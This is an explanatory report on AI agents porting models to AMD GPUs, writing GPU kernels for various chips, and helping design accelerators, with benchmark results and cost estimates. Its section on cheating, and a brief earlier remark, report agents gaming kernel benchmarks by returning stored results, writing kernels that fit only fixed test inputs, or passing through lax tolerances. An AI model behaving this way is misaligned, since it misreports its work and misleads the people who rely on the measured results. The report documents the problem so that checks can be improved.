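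One attention kernel initially took twice as long on the MI350X as on a B200, because many threads were adding to the same numbers in memory. This is slow on the MI350X, whose cores are spread over eight pieces of silicon that have to coordinate each addition. An agent rewrote the kernel to keep running totals in registers and write each result to memory once. The time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the kernel now ran 15% to 20% faster than on the B200. The agent got this fix from a library of tuning rules written by human experts.

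Porting alone still left much of the chip's potential unused. For a model that ranks posts, the engineers gained 26% by changing the training set-up to use the MI350X's larger memory. They enlarged the batches, stored intermediate results instead of computing them twice, and moved large lookup tables from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. With better kernels as well, the model trained 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. They also found that the larger memory could hold a more accurate version of one model, with 16 to 20 attention layers instead of 8. That version would have needed more B200s. Meta's models and software had been tuned for Nvidia's chips for years, and AMD's chips matched Nvidia's results only after similar tuning.

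The comparison of individual kernels is revealing:

| Kind of kernel | Time on MI350X as a multiple of time on B200 |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Kernels generated by PyTorch's compiler | 0.99 to 1.22 |
| Lookups in large tables | 0.61 to 1.04 |
| Kernels written by hand in Triton | 0.48 to 0.94 |

AMD's MI350X did worst at matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most to today's AI, although its peak speed is almost the same as the Nvidia chip's. Some models use a number format that the MI350X has no circuits for, so it emulates each multiplication in that format with three 16-bit ones. Nvidia's library also handles matrices of unusual shapes better because Nvidia has worked on it for longer. Custom kernels, which get less attention from Nvidia, were easier to match.

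Meta's engineers also had to deal with hardware that sometimes produced wrong numbers without crashing. They built a check that repeats a calculation and compares the results across the GPUs in a server to find the faulty one. The rate of failed training runs has more than halved since its peak and is approaching the rate on Meta's Nvidia GPUs, but has not reached it. The work was a large effort, since the paper has nearly 60 authors and Meta had been running finished models on AMD GPUs since 2024.

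### Serving a model from many machines

Serving a large model to many users is also harder than running it on one machine. Companies often use separate machines for reading prompts and for generating text, and send stored conversations from the first to the second. They also spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over dozens of GPUs, so that each GPU holds only a few. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's software could use most of these techniques individually but often broke when combining them. By July 2026 some combinations worked, but only for particular models and arrangements of machines.

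Some of the failures were hard to notice. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on a test of school maths problems when AMD's software used separate machines together with a certain way of dividing attention among GPUs. It scored above 95% without that way of dividing attention. Another fault lowered the score to about 80% when the system handled 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at every other load. In an earlier, worse form of this fault, the model wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero because a kernel used a block of memory without clearing it first. AMD fixed that in June but declined to prioritize the remaining errors. An agent that tuned the software for speed and checked the model's answers only at 32 simultaneous requests would have missed the errors at 64.

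Automated tests are supposed to catch such faults, and the most useful ones block a software change until it passes. AMD wanted its blocking tests for vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to reach at least 90% of the coverage of Nvidia's by late July. It missed this goal after managers moved GPUs away from the team. Nvidia's network cards were tested nightly for serving with Kubernetes, the standard software for managing many servers, but AMD had no equivalent tests.

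The main obstacle was a shortage of AMD's own GPUs, which AI agents make worse. An agent has to run its code on a GPU to test it, and one engineer may have dozens of agents working at once. AMD was giving its developers 2,000 more GPUs in July and planned to add another 6,000 later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimated that AMD's developers would still have less than a tenth as many GPUs as Nvidia's.

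Agents are also helping to fix the software. At SemiAnalysis, a team of 2.5 engineers, by the article's count, used them to get new models running on AMD and Nvidia chips on the day of release and to fix bugs in the public serving software. The article says a team that small could not have done this three to six months earlier. It also warns that agents will cheat on speed tests unless developers prevent it.

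### AMD's newer chips are more like Nvidia's

Anthropic has ordered the MI455X, which is much closer to Nvidia's designs than the MI355X was. Shan and colleagues call its instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Threads now run in groups of 32, as on Nvidia's chips, instead of 64. A new circuit copies blocks of data into a core's fast memory without using registers, almost exactly as Nvidia's does. AMD has also simplified its caches and added support for Nvidia's 4-bit number format. However, it has not followed Nvidia in multiplying ever larger blocks at a time.

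AMD may have made these changes partly because so much software assumes Nvidia's design, and because AMD's complicated caches had long been a nuisance to kernel programmers. Or Nvidia's design may simply be better for transformers, in which case AMD would have adopted a similar one anyway. Either way, the changes make it easier to move transformers between the two companies' chips but don't help methods that suit neither.

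The redesigned MI455X needs different kernels from the MI355X, so for now Anthropic will probably have to redo much of what Claude did. This would be a good reason not to buy from a company that changes its designs so much if each port took a year and dozens of engineers, but it hardly matters if an AI can do the work in a few days. Being able to port quickly with few engineers is therefore more valuable than a single success suggests, because chip makers keep bringing out new designs.

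### Why this was an easy case

Running Claude on AMD chips ranks lowest on the scale of paradigm change because it uses the same method on another vendor's chip. The model kept its weights and performed the same operations. AMD's chip also has matrix units about as fast as Nvidia's, so nearly all of the hardware penalty came from software, and good kernels could remove it.

Claude also had help that it would lack with a new paradigm. Anthropic already had a working version of the model, so Claude could check a kernel's output against known correct results. It could work out how fast a good kernel should be from the chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth. When an unfamiliar method runs slowly, the cause may be a bad kernel or the method itself, as researchers found with capsule networks. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so Claude had plenty of code to learn from. The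 model was also already trained, whereas a new kind of AI needs fast training software before anyone can tell whether it is any good.

The case still weakens step 3 of the argument, the claim that a new method's early advantage is too small to justify rebuilding software and chips. An AI that can write fast kernels for a chip with patchy documentation could probably also have written the kernels that capsule networks lacked in 2019. Such an AI would help methods that are slow only because nobody has written good software for them, but it would do little for a method built on comparisons or logical rules, which would still have to run on the slower general arithmetic units of either company's chips.

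### What remains of CUDA's advantage

Investors often call Nvidia's software advantage the "CUDA moat". *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, argues that this moat consisted mainly of labour costs. Even if a rival's chip was as fast as Nvidia's, customers had to pay engineers for months or years to adapt their software to it. If AI can do this in days, customers can choose chips by price, speed and availability. The article quotes the analyst Austin Lyons as saying that the era of the CUDA moat is over.

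Shan and colleagues conclude instead that fast kernels on a single machine no longer set Nvidia apart, and that its lead now lies in making many machines, their network and their software work together. Since early 2024, open software for Nvidia's chips has combined processing prompts on separate machines with spreading a model's experts across many chips. The first public instructions for doing this on AMD's chips appeared in January 2026.

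These views are largely compatible, because most of what AMD lacks is still software. SemiAnalysis once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia and now thinks it has a great one, if it can get its new racks built and find enough GPUs for its developers. But some faults appear only with many machines and a particular number of users, and these are expensive to find even when agents make programming cheap. Nvidia can also use agents, and it has more GPUs to run them on.

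CUDA is probably much less of a barrier to switching from Nvidia than it used to be for customers like Anthropic, which have strong models of their own and can afford to adapt software for their own use. Smaller customers depend on public software, so they will have to wait until AMD's is more reliable. Developers of a new paradigm that needed its own kind of chip would be worse off than either group. Claude had a rack of finished GPUs to test its kernels on, which AMD was eager to supply. A new kind of chip would have to exist in sufficient numbers before an AI could test its software this way.

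## Chip code written by AI

When Claude ported prompt processing to AMD's chips, it had a working version of the same model to compare with and plenty of existing kernels to learn from. A new paradigm would need kernels for operations that few people have optimised, possibly on a chip that few people have programmed. AI will lower this barrier only if it can write fast kernels when it has little human work to copy.

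### How an agent writes a kernel

KernelBench set the pattern in 2025 for testing how well AI models write chip code. In each of its 250 tasks, the model must replace a short PyTorch program with a faster kernel. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 285 tasks. On Nvidia chips, the best model of the time wrote a correct kernel on its first try for 52.6% of them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that by September 2026, GPT-5.6 could do this for 91.1% of KernelBench's simplest tasks. However, its kernels were faster than PyTorch on only 22 of 56 tasks, typically by about 24%.

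Most kernel-writing systems now let the model work as an agent that tests and improves its own code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, gave each agent up to 350 turns to repeat the following loop:

1. The agent reads a slow but correct reference program and writes a kernel that should give the same results.
2. It compiles the kernel and fixes any errors that the compiler reports.
3. A test program runs the kernel and the reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
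4. If the outputs match, the test program times the kernel. The agent can also run a profiler, which shows where the time goes, for example whether the matrix units are waiting for memory.
5. The agent revises the kernel and starts again. At the end, the fastest correct version counts.

There are now many such agents. *AscendOptimizer* (2026) lists AMD's GEAK among those that improve CUDA or Triton kernels with this kind of feedback.

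### The 2026 FlashInfer contest

FlashInfer is an open-source library of kernels for serving language models. A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference asked teams to beat its kernels with AI-written code on Nvidia's B200. The tests followed FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark based on operations from recent language models.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their entries in a contest, kernels for which no person wrote any CUDA code. In the official evaluation, their mixture-of-experts kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with 1.68 times for the best entry in the track for human-assisted agents. The agents used about a billion tokens on this kernel. People still designed the workflow, supplied references and redirected the agents when they got stuck. Left alone, the agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, dropped useful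 changes because of unrelated bugs, and overlooked published kernels they could have learned from.

A team at Baidu measured the value of human help more directly. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, compared kernels from agents that people guided with kernels from a fully autonomous system. The table gives each kernel's speed as a multiple of FlashInfer's, according to the team's own measurements:

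| Operation | With human guidance | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The autonomous kernels were 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than the guided ones, and two were slower than FlashInfer's. Human guidance may not explain the whole difference, because the autonomous kernels came from a different agent system. Even so, both teams found people most useful for choosing a direction, and neither team needed people to write the code.

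### Why some speedups are so large

A speedup of 29.68 says as much about the old kernel as about the new one. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, studied this on CPUs designed by Arm. They gave agents 79 kernels from four software collections and allowed each agent 40 uses of its compiling and testing tools. Some of the human-written kernels were far better optimised than others, which one can see by comparing them with plain code that does not use the chip's vector instructions:

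| Collection | Speed of human-written kernels, relative to plain code | Speed of the best agent's kernels, relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Arm SIMD Loops | 4 | 1.56 |
| ncnn | 5 | 2.74 |
| llama.cpp | 11 | 1.95 |
| KleidiAI | 40 | 0.70 |

The agents beat the three general collections but not KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned library for AI. They also gained less on individual kernels that experts had already sped up more. For one simple operation in llama.cpp, the experts' version was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and agents typically made that version six times faster.

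This is good news for a new paradigm, because its kernels would start out badly optimised, as those of capsule networks did.

### Finding a better design

The fastest kernels often depend on a mathematical idea, such as FlashAttention's way of computing softmax in pieces. Li and colleagues tested whether agents find such ideas by themselves. They chose 26 tasks for which experts had found a clever design, and ran each agent with and without a written explanation of it. The explanation contained no code.

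One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. The task is to multiply a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix by a series of five smaller square matrices. The obvious program updates the large matrix five times. The experts' design multiplies the square matrices together first and applies the result to the large matrix twice, which gives nearly the same answer with less computation.

For the three strongest models, explanations of the experts' designs raised the average speedup from 1.69 to 2.49. So the agents could implement these designs reasonably well but had missed many of them on their own. Nobody could give them such explanations for a truly new method. But the speedup is only about 1.5 times lower without them, which is a small loss compared with the hardware penalties of 10 times or more that many alternatives face.

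People may also be able to help without knowing the answer. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, first built an autonomous agent to write an attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips. After 62 hours, its kernel ran at only half the speed of FlashAttention-3. On the same tests, a kernel from an agent that got short questions from a person ran at 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed. One such question was whether a limit the agent claimed came from the chip or from the agent's own design. The whole difference can't be attributed to the questions, because the autonomous agent also started a new session for every step and had to follow a fixed list of techniques.

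After more work, kernels from the agent whose results had been questioned averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on Hopper and 1.46 times that of FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell. Experts had spent months on each FlashAttention kernel, so AI can still improve the incumbent's software too.

### From a faster kernel to a faster program

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a program that uses it. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect:

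overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the kernel's share of the running time and s is the kernel's speedup. Suppose a kernel takes 40% of the running time and becomes three times as fast. It now takes 13.3% of the original time, and the other 60% stays the same. The program finishes in 73.3% of the original time, so it runs 1.36 times as fast.

Agarwal and colleagues measured p for seven workloads. In a language model with 70 billion weights, 85.9% of the time went to operations that they considered already optimal, mostly matrix multiplication in Nvidia's library and FlashAttention. Operations that AI-written kernels might speed up took 8.9%. They expected a total gain of about 1.3%, based on how often and by how much GPT-5.6 had beaten PyTorch. In a recommendation model, which spends much of its time looking up entries in large tables, operations that AI-written kernels might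 speed up took 58.2% of the time, and the expected gain was 8.6%.

The estimate for language models is probably too low, since Oliaro and colleagues have shown that FlashAttention was not optimal. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite the main matrix multiplication kernels of two small language models for the exact matrix sizes each model uses. On an Arm server CPU, the models processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast as with llama.cpp's own kernels and generated text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast.

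In a new paradigm, p would be close to 1, because nearly all the running time would go to kernels that nobody had tuned. AI that writes good kernels cheaply should therefore speed up a new method more than it speeds up transformers. This partly answers the worry that AI would improve the incumbent's software as much as its rivals'.

Companies also need kernels that suit their own workloads. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 operations from Alibaba's servers and weighted each operation by its share of the running time. The models had to write for a non-Nvidia chip in FlyDSL, an AMD language almost absent from their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed more than 90% of the correctness tests. But GPT-5.5, which had the best weighted score, reached only 10.7% of the maximum speed under the roofline model.

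Human-written kernels also often fall far short of this limit, so the result is less bad than it sounds. On a typical operation, Opus 4.7's code was 0.99 times as fast as the kernel that Alibaba used. It typically reached 20.7% of the possible speed on operations limited by memory bandwidth, but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic. Using matrix units well takes careful scheduling, which the models had not mastered in this language. A method that doesn't use matrix units might be easier for the models to program well, but its maximum speed would also be lower.

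### Chips with little public code

Wen and colleagues gave seven models the same tasks for three makers' chips. The table shows the best first-try result on each:

| Chip | Kernel language | Correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | CUDA | 52.6% |
| Google TPU | Pallas | 8.4% |
| Huawei Ascend | Ascend C | 2.5% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since the internet contains far more CUDA code than Pallas or Ascend C. If they are right, CUDA's popularity gives Nvidia an advantage even when AI writes all the code, and a new paradigm with its own chip and language would start with almost no examples.

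The models' mistakes support this explanation. About three-quarters of the compilation failures on Huawei's chip included an error message that typically appears when a program calls a function that doesn't exist, so the models were apparently guessing at the language. But Pallas kernels are short Python programs, so a difficult language can hardly be the whole reason for the low Pallas scores.

However, a language's design matters as well as the model's familiarity with it. Agarwal and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write the same kernels in CUDA and in Triton. It got none right in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton, although CUDA is 14 years older. Most of its CUDA code failed to compile because of errors in the set-up code around the kernel. A new chip could partly make up for its lack of examples if its language spares programmers such details.

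The gap persisted in newer models. GPT-5.2 solved 92% of a set of simple tasks in CUDA within four tries but only 14% in Ascend C, according to Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*. But models do much better when they get information about the chip:

- **One example.** When Wen and colleagues replaced a generic example in the prompt with one from the same category of task, GPT-4o went from 0% to 35.3% on matrix multiplication for Huawei's chip.
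- **Organised notes.** Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, supplied notes on the Huawei chip's memory, rules and functions. Success on simple operations that treat each number separately rose from 57% to 86%. One operation, which adds the same list of numbers to every row of a matrix, stayed at 0%.
- **Lessons from earlier attempts.** *CANN Bench* (2026) reports that a method called EvoKernel, which stores and reuses such lessons, raised correctness on Huawei's chip from 11% to 83%.
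- **Selected documentation.** *JAXBench* (2026) is a set of 50 tasks for Google's TPUs. Chun reports that good documentation raised the share of correct attempts there from 5.8% to 37.3%.

Developers can also train a model further on a rare programming language. NKI-Agent does this for Amazon's Trainium chips, but expert examples are scarce and the training is expensive, according to *From Experience to Expertise* (2026). AccelOpt, also for Trainium, leaves the model unchanged. It puts a programming guide in the prompt, collects lessons by comparing slow and fast kernels, and tries 144 new kernels in each of 16 rounds.

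### New instructions on a familiar chip

Comparing chips from different makers mixes up several things, including how good their compilers are. Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with Arm's SME2, a recent extension that adds matrix instructions to CPUs. Arm's older vector instructions work on rows of numbers, whereas SME2 can add up products in a two-dimensional tile. The test used the same six AI kernels with both sets of instructions. The table shows the speed of the agents' kernels as a share of the speed of Arm's own:

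| Model | Older vector instructions | SME2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 7% |

Three of the five models fell to less than half their earlier standing, including GLM-5.3, which had been the best with the older instructions. Opus 4.8 used the new tiles in 15 of its 18 final kernels, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them in only one. The test is small, and Opus 4.8's results varied a lot between runs, but models that do equally well with familiar instructions clearly differ in how well they adapt.

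GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the five, wrote slower code when it could use newer instructions. On a larger set of 20 kernels, its code reached 14.1% of the speed of the experts' code when it could use only the oldest instructions and 8.5% when it could use all of them. Arm's documentation improved its results, but mainly because the model then used the old instructions more often. A weak model may write code for a new chip much as it would for an old one, which would hide the new chip's advantages.

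### Learning a new chip in 12 days

Chun's study is the most relevant to a new paradigm because it used much newer models on a chip with very little public code. The chip was the RNGD, from the Korean company FuriosaAI, and its kernel language was recent and had little documentation. In a September 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had to speed up three kernels for a small language model.

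Before writing fast kernels, the agents studied the chip. They summarized the language's manual and checked the summary's 716 citations against the original. They also ran small experiments on the hardware, one of which showed that loading weights with both halves of the chip was only 1.47 times as fast as with one half, so the two halves had to share some bottleneck. Whenever the compiler rejected a program, the agents could record the reason as a rule, and they ended up with 141 rules. When FuriosaAI's software changed mid-contest, they retested the rules and rewrote 16.

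After 12 days, the three kernels ran 3.75, 11.17 and 19.16 times as fast as the official versions. They took only 11% to 25% longer than the chip needed just to load the weights, so they could not get much faster. The entry ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard.

This was a single run on one chip, and nobody tested how the agents would have done without their study phase. The kernels also performed ordinary transformer operations on a chip designed for them. Memory bandwidth limited the kernels' speed, and agents tend to do best on kernels of that kind. Still, the run shows that current models can learn to program an unfamiliar accelerator well in less than two weeks.

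Other agents have adapted whole serving systems. In *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the K100AI, a Chinese accelerator that does not use CUDA. The agent started from the chip maker's software for a newer chip. Its first working version took 113 milliseconds per token on long texts, which it then cut to 43. On the A800, an older Nvidia GPU without circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the existing software ran out of memory because it converted whole matrices to another format at once. The agent wrote a kernel that converts one tile at a time. Chen and colleagues did not compare these results with an expert's port, so it is hard to tell how good they are.

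The abundance of CUDA code seems to give Nvidia an advantage in AI-written software, but the advantage is shrinking. In 2025, models mostly failed when writing code for other chips. With the best models of late 2026, writing for another chip may take an extra week or two of study and testing, which would not deter anyone who had already paid for a new chip.

### Cheating and the cost of checking

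Agents sometimes get a high score without writing a faster kernel. Early in Luo and colleagues' project, some kernels appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch because they returned stored results from an earlier run. In Chun's contest, the agents proposed kernels that worked only for the fixed test inputs. Chun first accepted these to see how much they would raise the score, then banned them as cheating. In Alibaba's tests, several models often called existing library functions instead of writing the kernel. This code gave correct answers, so a test of correctness alone would have overstated what the models could do.

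A poorly designed test can also pass incorrect kernels. KernelBench accepts small numerical errors, and in 4 of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the correct answers were so small that a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. One kernel with a reported 283-fold speedup had written only 0.3% of its output. Another incorrect kernel was the team's best result for two days before anyone noticed the error.

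Checking AI-written kernels well takes a lot of work. Agarwal and colleagues had to measure errors relative to the size of the answer, check how much of the output each kernel had written, and time every promising kernel again in a separate process. They still found ten errors in their own measurements across 19 experiments, and two of these errors had hidden real speedups. Chun's agents compared a new kernel with the previous best up to 11 times before accepting it, because a program's speed could vary between runs. Even then, a useless change had a 7% to 9% chance of passing a single test, although a second rule requiring a minimum gain stopped some of these changes.

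Checking kernels would be harder in some ways for a new paradigm. The agent needs only a slow reference program to compare outputs against, which the method's inventor can provide. But people know from experience that transformers tolerate small rounding errors, and nobody would know whether a new method does. Developers might have to train or run the whole system to find out whether a slightly inaccurate kernel is harmful. Verified programs would be easier to check in this respect, because their outputs should match the reference exactly.

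### Operations other than matrix multiplication

Most of these tests use operations from neural networks, but a few come closer to what a different kind of AI might need. Arm's SIMD Loops collection includes text processing and searching, and most of the agents beat nearly all of its 24 human-written kernels. Agarwal and colleagues also wrote 12 tasks based on recommendation models, which rely on table lookups. GPT-5.6's kernels beat PyTorch on five of them, typically running about 1.6 times as fast. The best kernel combined eight lookups into one and ran 6.9 times as fast.

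Agents can write good code for operations unrelated to matrix multiplication, at least on well-known chips. Nobody seems to have tested them on an unfamiliar kind of operation and an unfamiliar chip at the same time, though a new paradigm with its own hardware would require them to handle both.

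## Chips designed with AI, and the time and money needed to make them

Kernels cannot add circuits to a chip, and FPGAs are too small for very large models. A large system built on comparisons or logical rules would therefore need a new chip. AI can now do much of the design work, but a factory still has to make the chip.

### From specification to data centre

Engineers begin with the architecture, which sets out the chip's arithmetic units, its memory and the connections between them. They then use a hardware language to describe what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Verification checks this description for errors, since nobody can rewire a chip after manufacture. Layout turns the description into a map of transistors and wires, which the company sends to the factory at tape-out.

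The table gives rough figures for a new accelerator with fixed costs of $200 million. Real projects can cost several times more or less, and the first four stages overlap.

| Stage | Time | Cost | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 6 months | $10 million | Yes |
| Circuit description | 6 to 12 months | $40 million | Yes |
| Verification | 9 to 15 months | $60 million | Yes, but long simulations remain |
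| Layout | 4 to 8 months | $40 million | Partly, since the design tools are slow |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 3 to 9 months | $30 million | No |
| Packaging and testing | 3 to 6 months | $20 million | A little |
| Deployment | Months in an existing data centre, years in a new one | About $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included | Hardly |

According to *RSI 的新闭环* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, chip design usually takes 18 to 24 months, and AI is cutting this to less than a year. The time needed after design depends on the manufacturing process. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) gives 3 to 4 months per tape-out cycle for an older 12-nanometre process and 6 to 9 months for a 3-nanometre one.

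Suppose design takes 24 months, manufacture 7, and packaging and testing 5, for a total of three years. If AI cut the design time by 90%, the first working chips would arrive after about 14 months, and 12 of those months would go to manufacture, packaging and testing. A serious error in the circuits would mean manufacturing the chips again, which is why companies spend so much on verification.

### AlphaChip

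Google has used AI for one part of layout for longer than almost anyone. A chip contains many large blocks, mostly memory, and their positions determine how far signals have to travel. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described Google's method, now called AlphaChip, in *Nature*, in 2021. A neural network places the blocks on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then fits the millions of small circuits around them, and the network gets a score:

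score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

Congestion is high where too many wires run through the same space, density is high where circuits are packed closely together, and a and b set how much each matters. After training on earlier chips, the network produced layouts in under six hours. According to Google, these were at least as good as layouts that took engineers months.

Other researchers disputed this. Google had published only part of its code, so in 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method. They found that it generally did no better than commercial software or simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, argued that Google's comparisons were weak and that outsiders could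 not check them because the chips were secret.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. They said the team had not first trained it on earlier chips, had used half as many GPUs and one-twentieth as many processes for gathering experience, and had stopped training too early. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of its TPUs since 2020. In Trillium, the 2024 generation, the method placed 25 blocks, and the wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in engineers' layouts.

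Google's continued use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that they beat those made by the best alternative software. Whether they do hardly matters for a new paradigm, because newcomers can use simulated annealing if it works just as well. Shortening the wires by 6% is also tiny compared with the penalty for methods that cannot use Rubin's matrix units, which can be 31- to 135-fold. Only a different architecture could remove most of that penalty.

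### Searching for a new architecture

Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, argues that people are bad at finding new architectures because they consider so few, and estimates that a well-funded company seriously explores 50 to 100 fundamentally different designs per generation. The industry also missed some fairly obvious ideas, such as using separate hardware for reading prompts and for generating text. This could raise output by 1.8 to 2.5 times, but for years companies sold one kind of chip for both.

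Sankaralingam tested whether language models can invent hardware, using 95 recent papers from computer architecture conferences. One model read the first three pages of each paper and described the problem without the solution. A second model proposed five solutions, and a third compared them with the one in the paper. The third model classified 232 of the 475 proposals as matching the published idea and 239 as different but workable.

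This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the judge was a language model that assessed written descriptions instead of measuring speed. The experiments include no comparison to support the introduction's claim of designs two to three times better than human ones. The numbers are also inconsistent, since another section gives 165 runs with only 32% exact matches. In every case, human researchers had already found a problem worth solving, which Sankaralingam considers the hard part.

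In a separate, more convincing test, Claude added nine published techniques to a standard processor simulator, taking 10 to 20 minutes for each. If this holds up for other simulators, researchers with an unusual method could quickly estimate how it would run on a chip designed for it before paying for one. The comparison of running times would then no longer depend on which chips are on sale.

Sankaralingam proposes a system that would generate 10,000 designs a week, filter them through increasingly detailed simulations, and learn from data on how existing chips perform in use. The paper also makes forecasts, with probabilities:

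- 65% that within two years somebody will take a chip with a truly new idea from a description of the workload to tape-out, with people setting only the goals and limits
- 65% that automated design will produce the AI accelerators with the best performance per dollar for running models
- 55% that these will deliver more than twice the performance per dollar of conventionally designed ones

Even if all three come true, incumbents would benefit first, because only companies with many chips in use have the performance data. Their chips mostly run transformers, while a new paradigm has no chips in use and no customer workloads to measure.

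Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, worked on the narrower problem of choosing the settings for an accelerator made of several small chips in one package. The chips can differ in arithmetic capacity, memory size and the pattern in which they move data. Testing one combination in a realistic simulation takes tens of minutes, so a search can run only a few dozen tests.

In an example with 324 combinations, a standard search method needed 86 tests to find the best one. Early on, it tried a chip with a lot of arithmetic capacity but too little memory, which scored poorly. Because the method used only the overall score, it then avoided chips with high arithmetic capacity until test 67. Beacon's language model used the simulator's full report, which showed where the time went, and found the best combination on its fifth test. On larger problems with equal numbers of tests, Beacon's designs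 scored 25.1% to 93.5% better than other search methods' designs on a combined measure of delay, energy and cost.

Li and colleagues tested these designs only in simulation. Beacon also chooses from a fixed list of options for accelerators that run neural networks. It could probably work from a different list, but people would have to write that list and build a simulator for it.

### Chips that AI has designed

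The most complete AI-designed accelerator so far is Redwood, which the startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026. Two people wrote a specification, and in under two weeks an AI system wrote and verified the circuit description, along with the firmware, drivers and kernels. Redwood runs language models with billions of weights, but only on an FPGA at 250 megahertz.

凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says the company projects that a manufactured Redwood would have 1.75 times the output of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use about half the power. The AI system can redo the design within 48 hours of a specification change, except for whole-chip tests, which have to wait for slow design tools. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, writes that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". The Jetson is also an old target, since Nvidia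 launched it in 2022 or 2023, depending on the version.

AI has designed general-purpose processors too. Sankaralingam cites Design Conductor, an agent that went from a short list of requirements to a processor core ready for tape-out in 12 hours. That core was conventional, but AI agents can apparently do more than copy existing designs. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a new processor architecture with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core that executes instructions in order. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83. The baseline is modest, since faster processors reorder their instructions, and nobody has manufactured Frostbite.

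OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, has got further. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom reached tape-out in about nine months, and 虎嗅网 presents the chip as an example of AI-assisted design. It is hard to tell how much time AI saved, because Broadcom has designed AI chips for years and has many finished circuit blocks to reuse. 虎嗅网 argues that newcomers' lack of such blocks is one of the main barriers in chip design, along with the lack of access to the private designs that AI systems would need to learn from.

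More AI-driven chip design is on the way. Synopsys is about to sell a set of seven design agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Investors valued Ricursive, a startup founded by AlphaChip's creators, at $4 billion.

AI may do less to shorten the work of making a new circuit useful. Krause, Schoeberl and Maroun (2026), in *Compiler and Hardware Co-Design for Accelerator Architectures*, point out that a new accelerator's software has to be developed alongside it, which is hard for small teams. Their prototype for matrix multiplication ran a test program 28 times as fast as a plain processor. But multiplication took only 1.64% of the program's running time on the prototype, so making that circuit faster would hardly have helped.

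### When a specialised chip pays for itself

A specialised chip has a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once, whether it sells one chip or a million. The simplest test is:

chips needed = fixed cost / saving per chip

A recent price gives a sense of scale. According to Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, a rack with 72 of AMD's MI455X GPUs costs $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $73,000 per GPU with its share of the rack. Suppose a new chip could do the same work for $63,000, before counting its fixed cost. It would then save $10,000 per chip. The table uses the $200 million project from above, in which design accounts for $150 million:

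| | Today | Design cost cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $150 million | $15 million |
| First manufacture, packaging and testing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total fixed cost | $200 million | $65 million |
| Chips needed | 20,000 | 6,500 |

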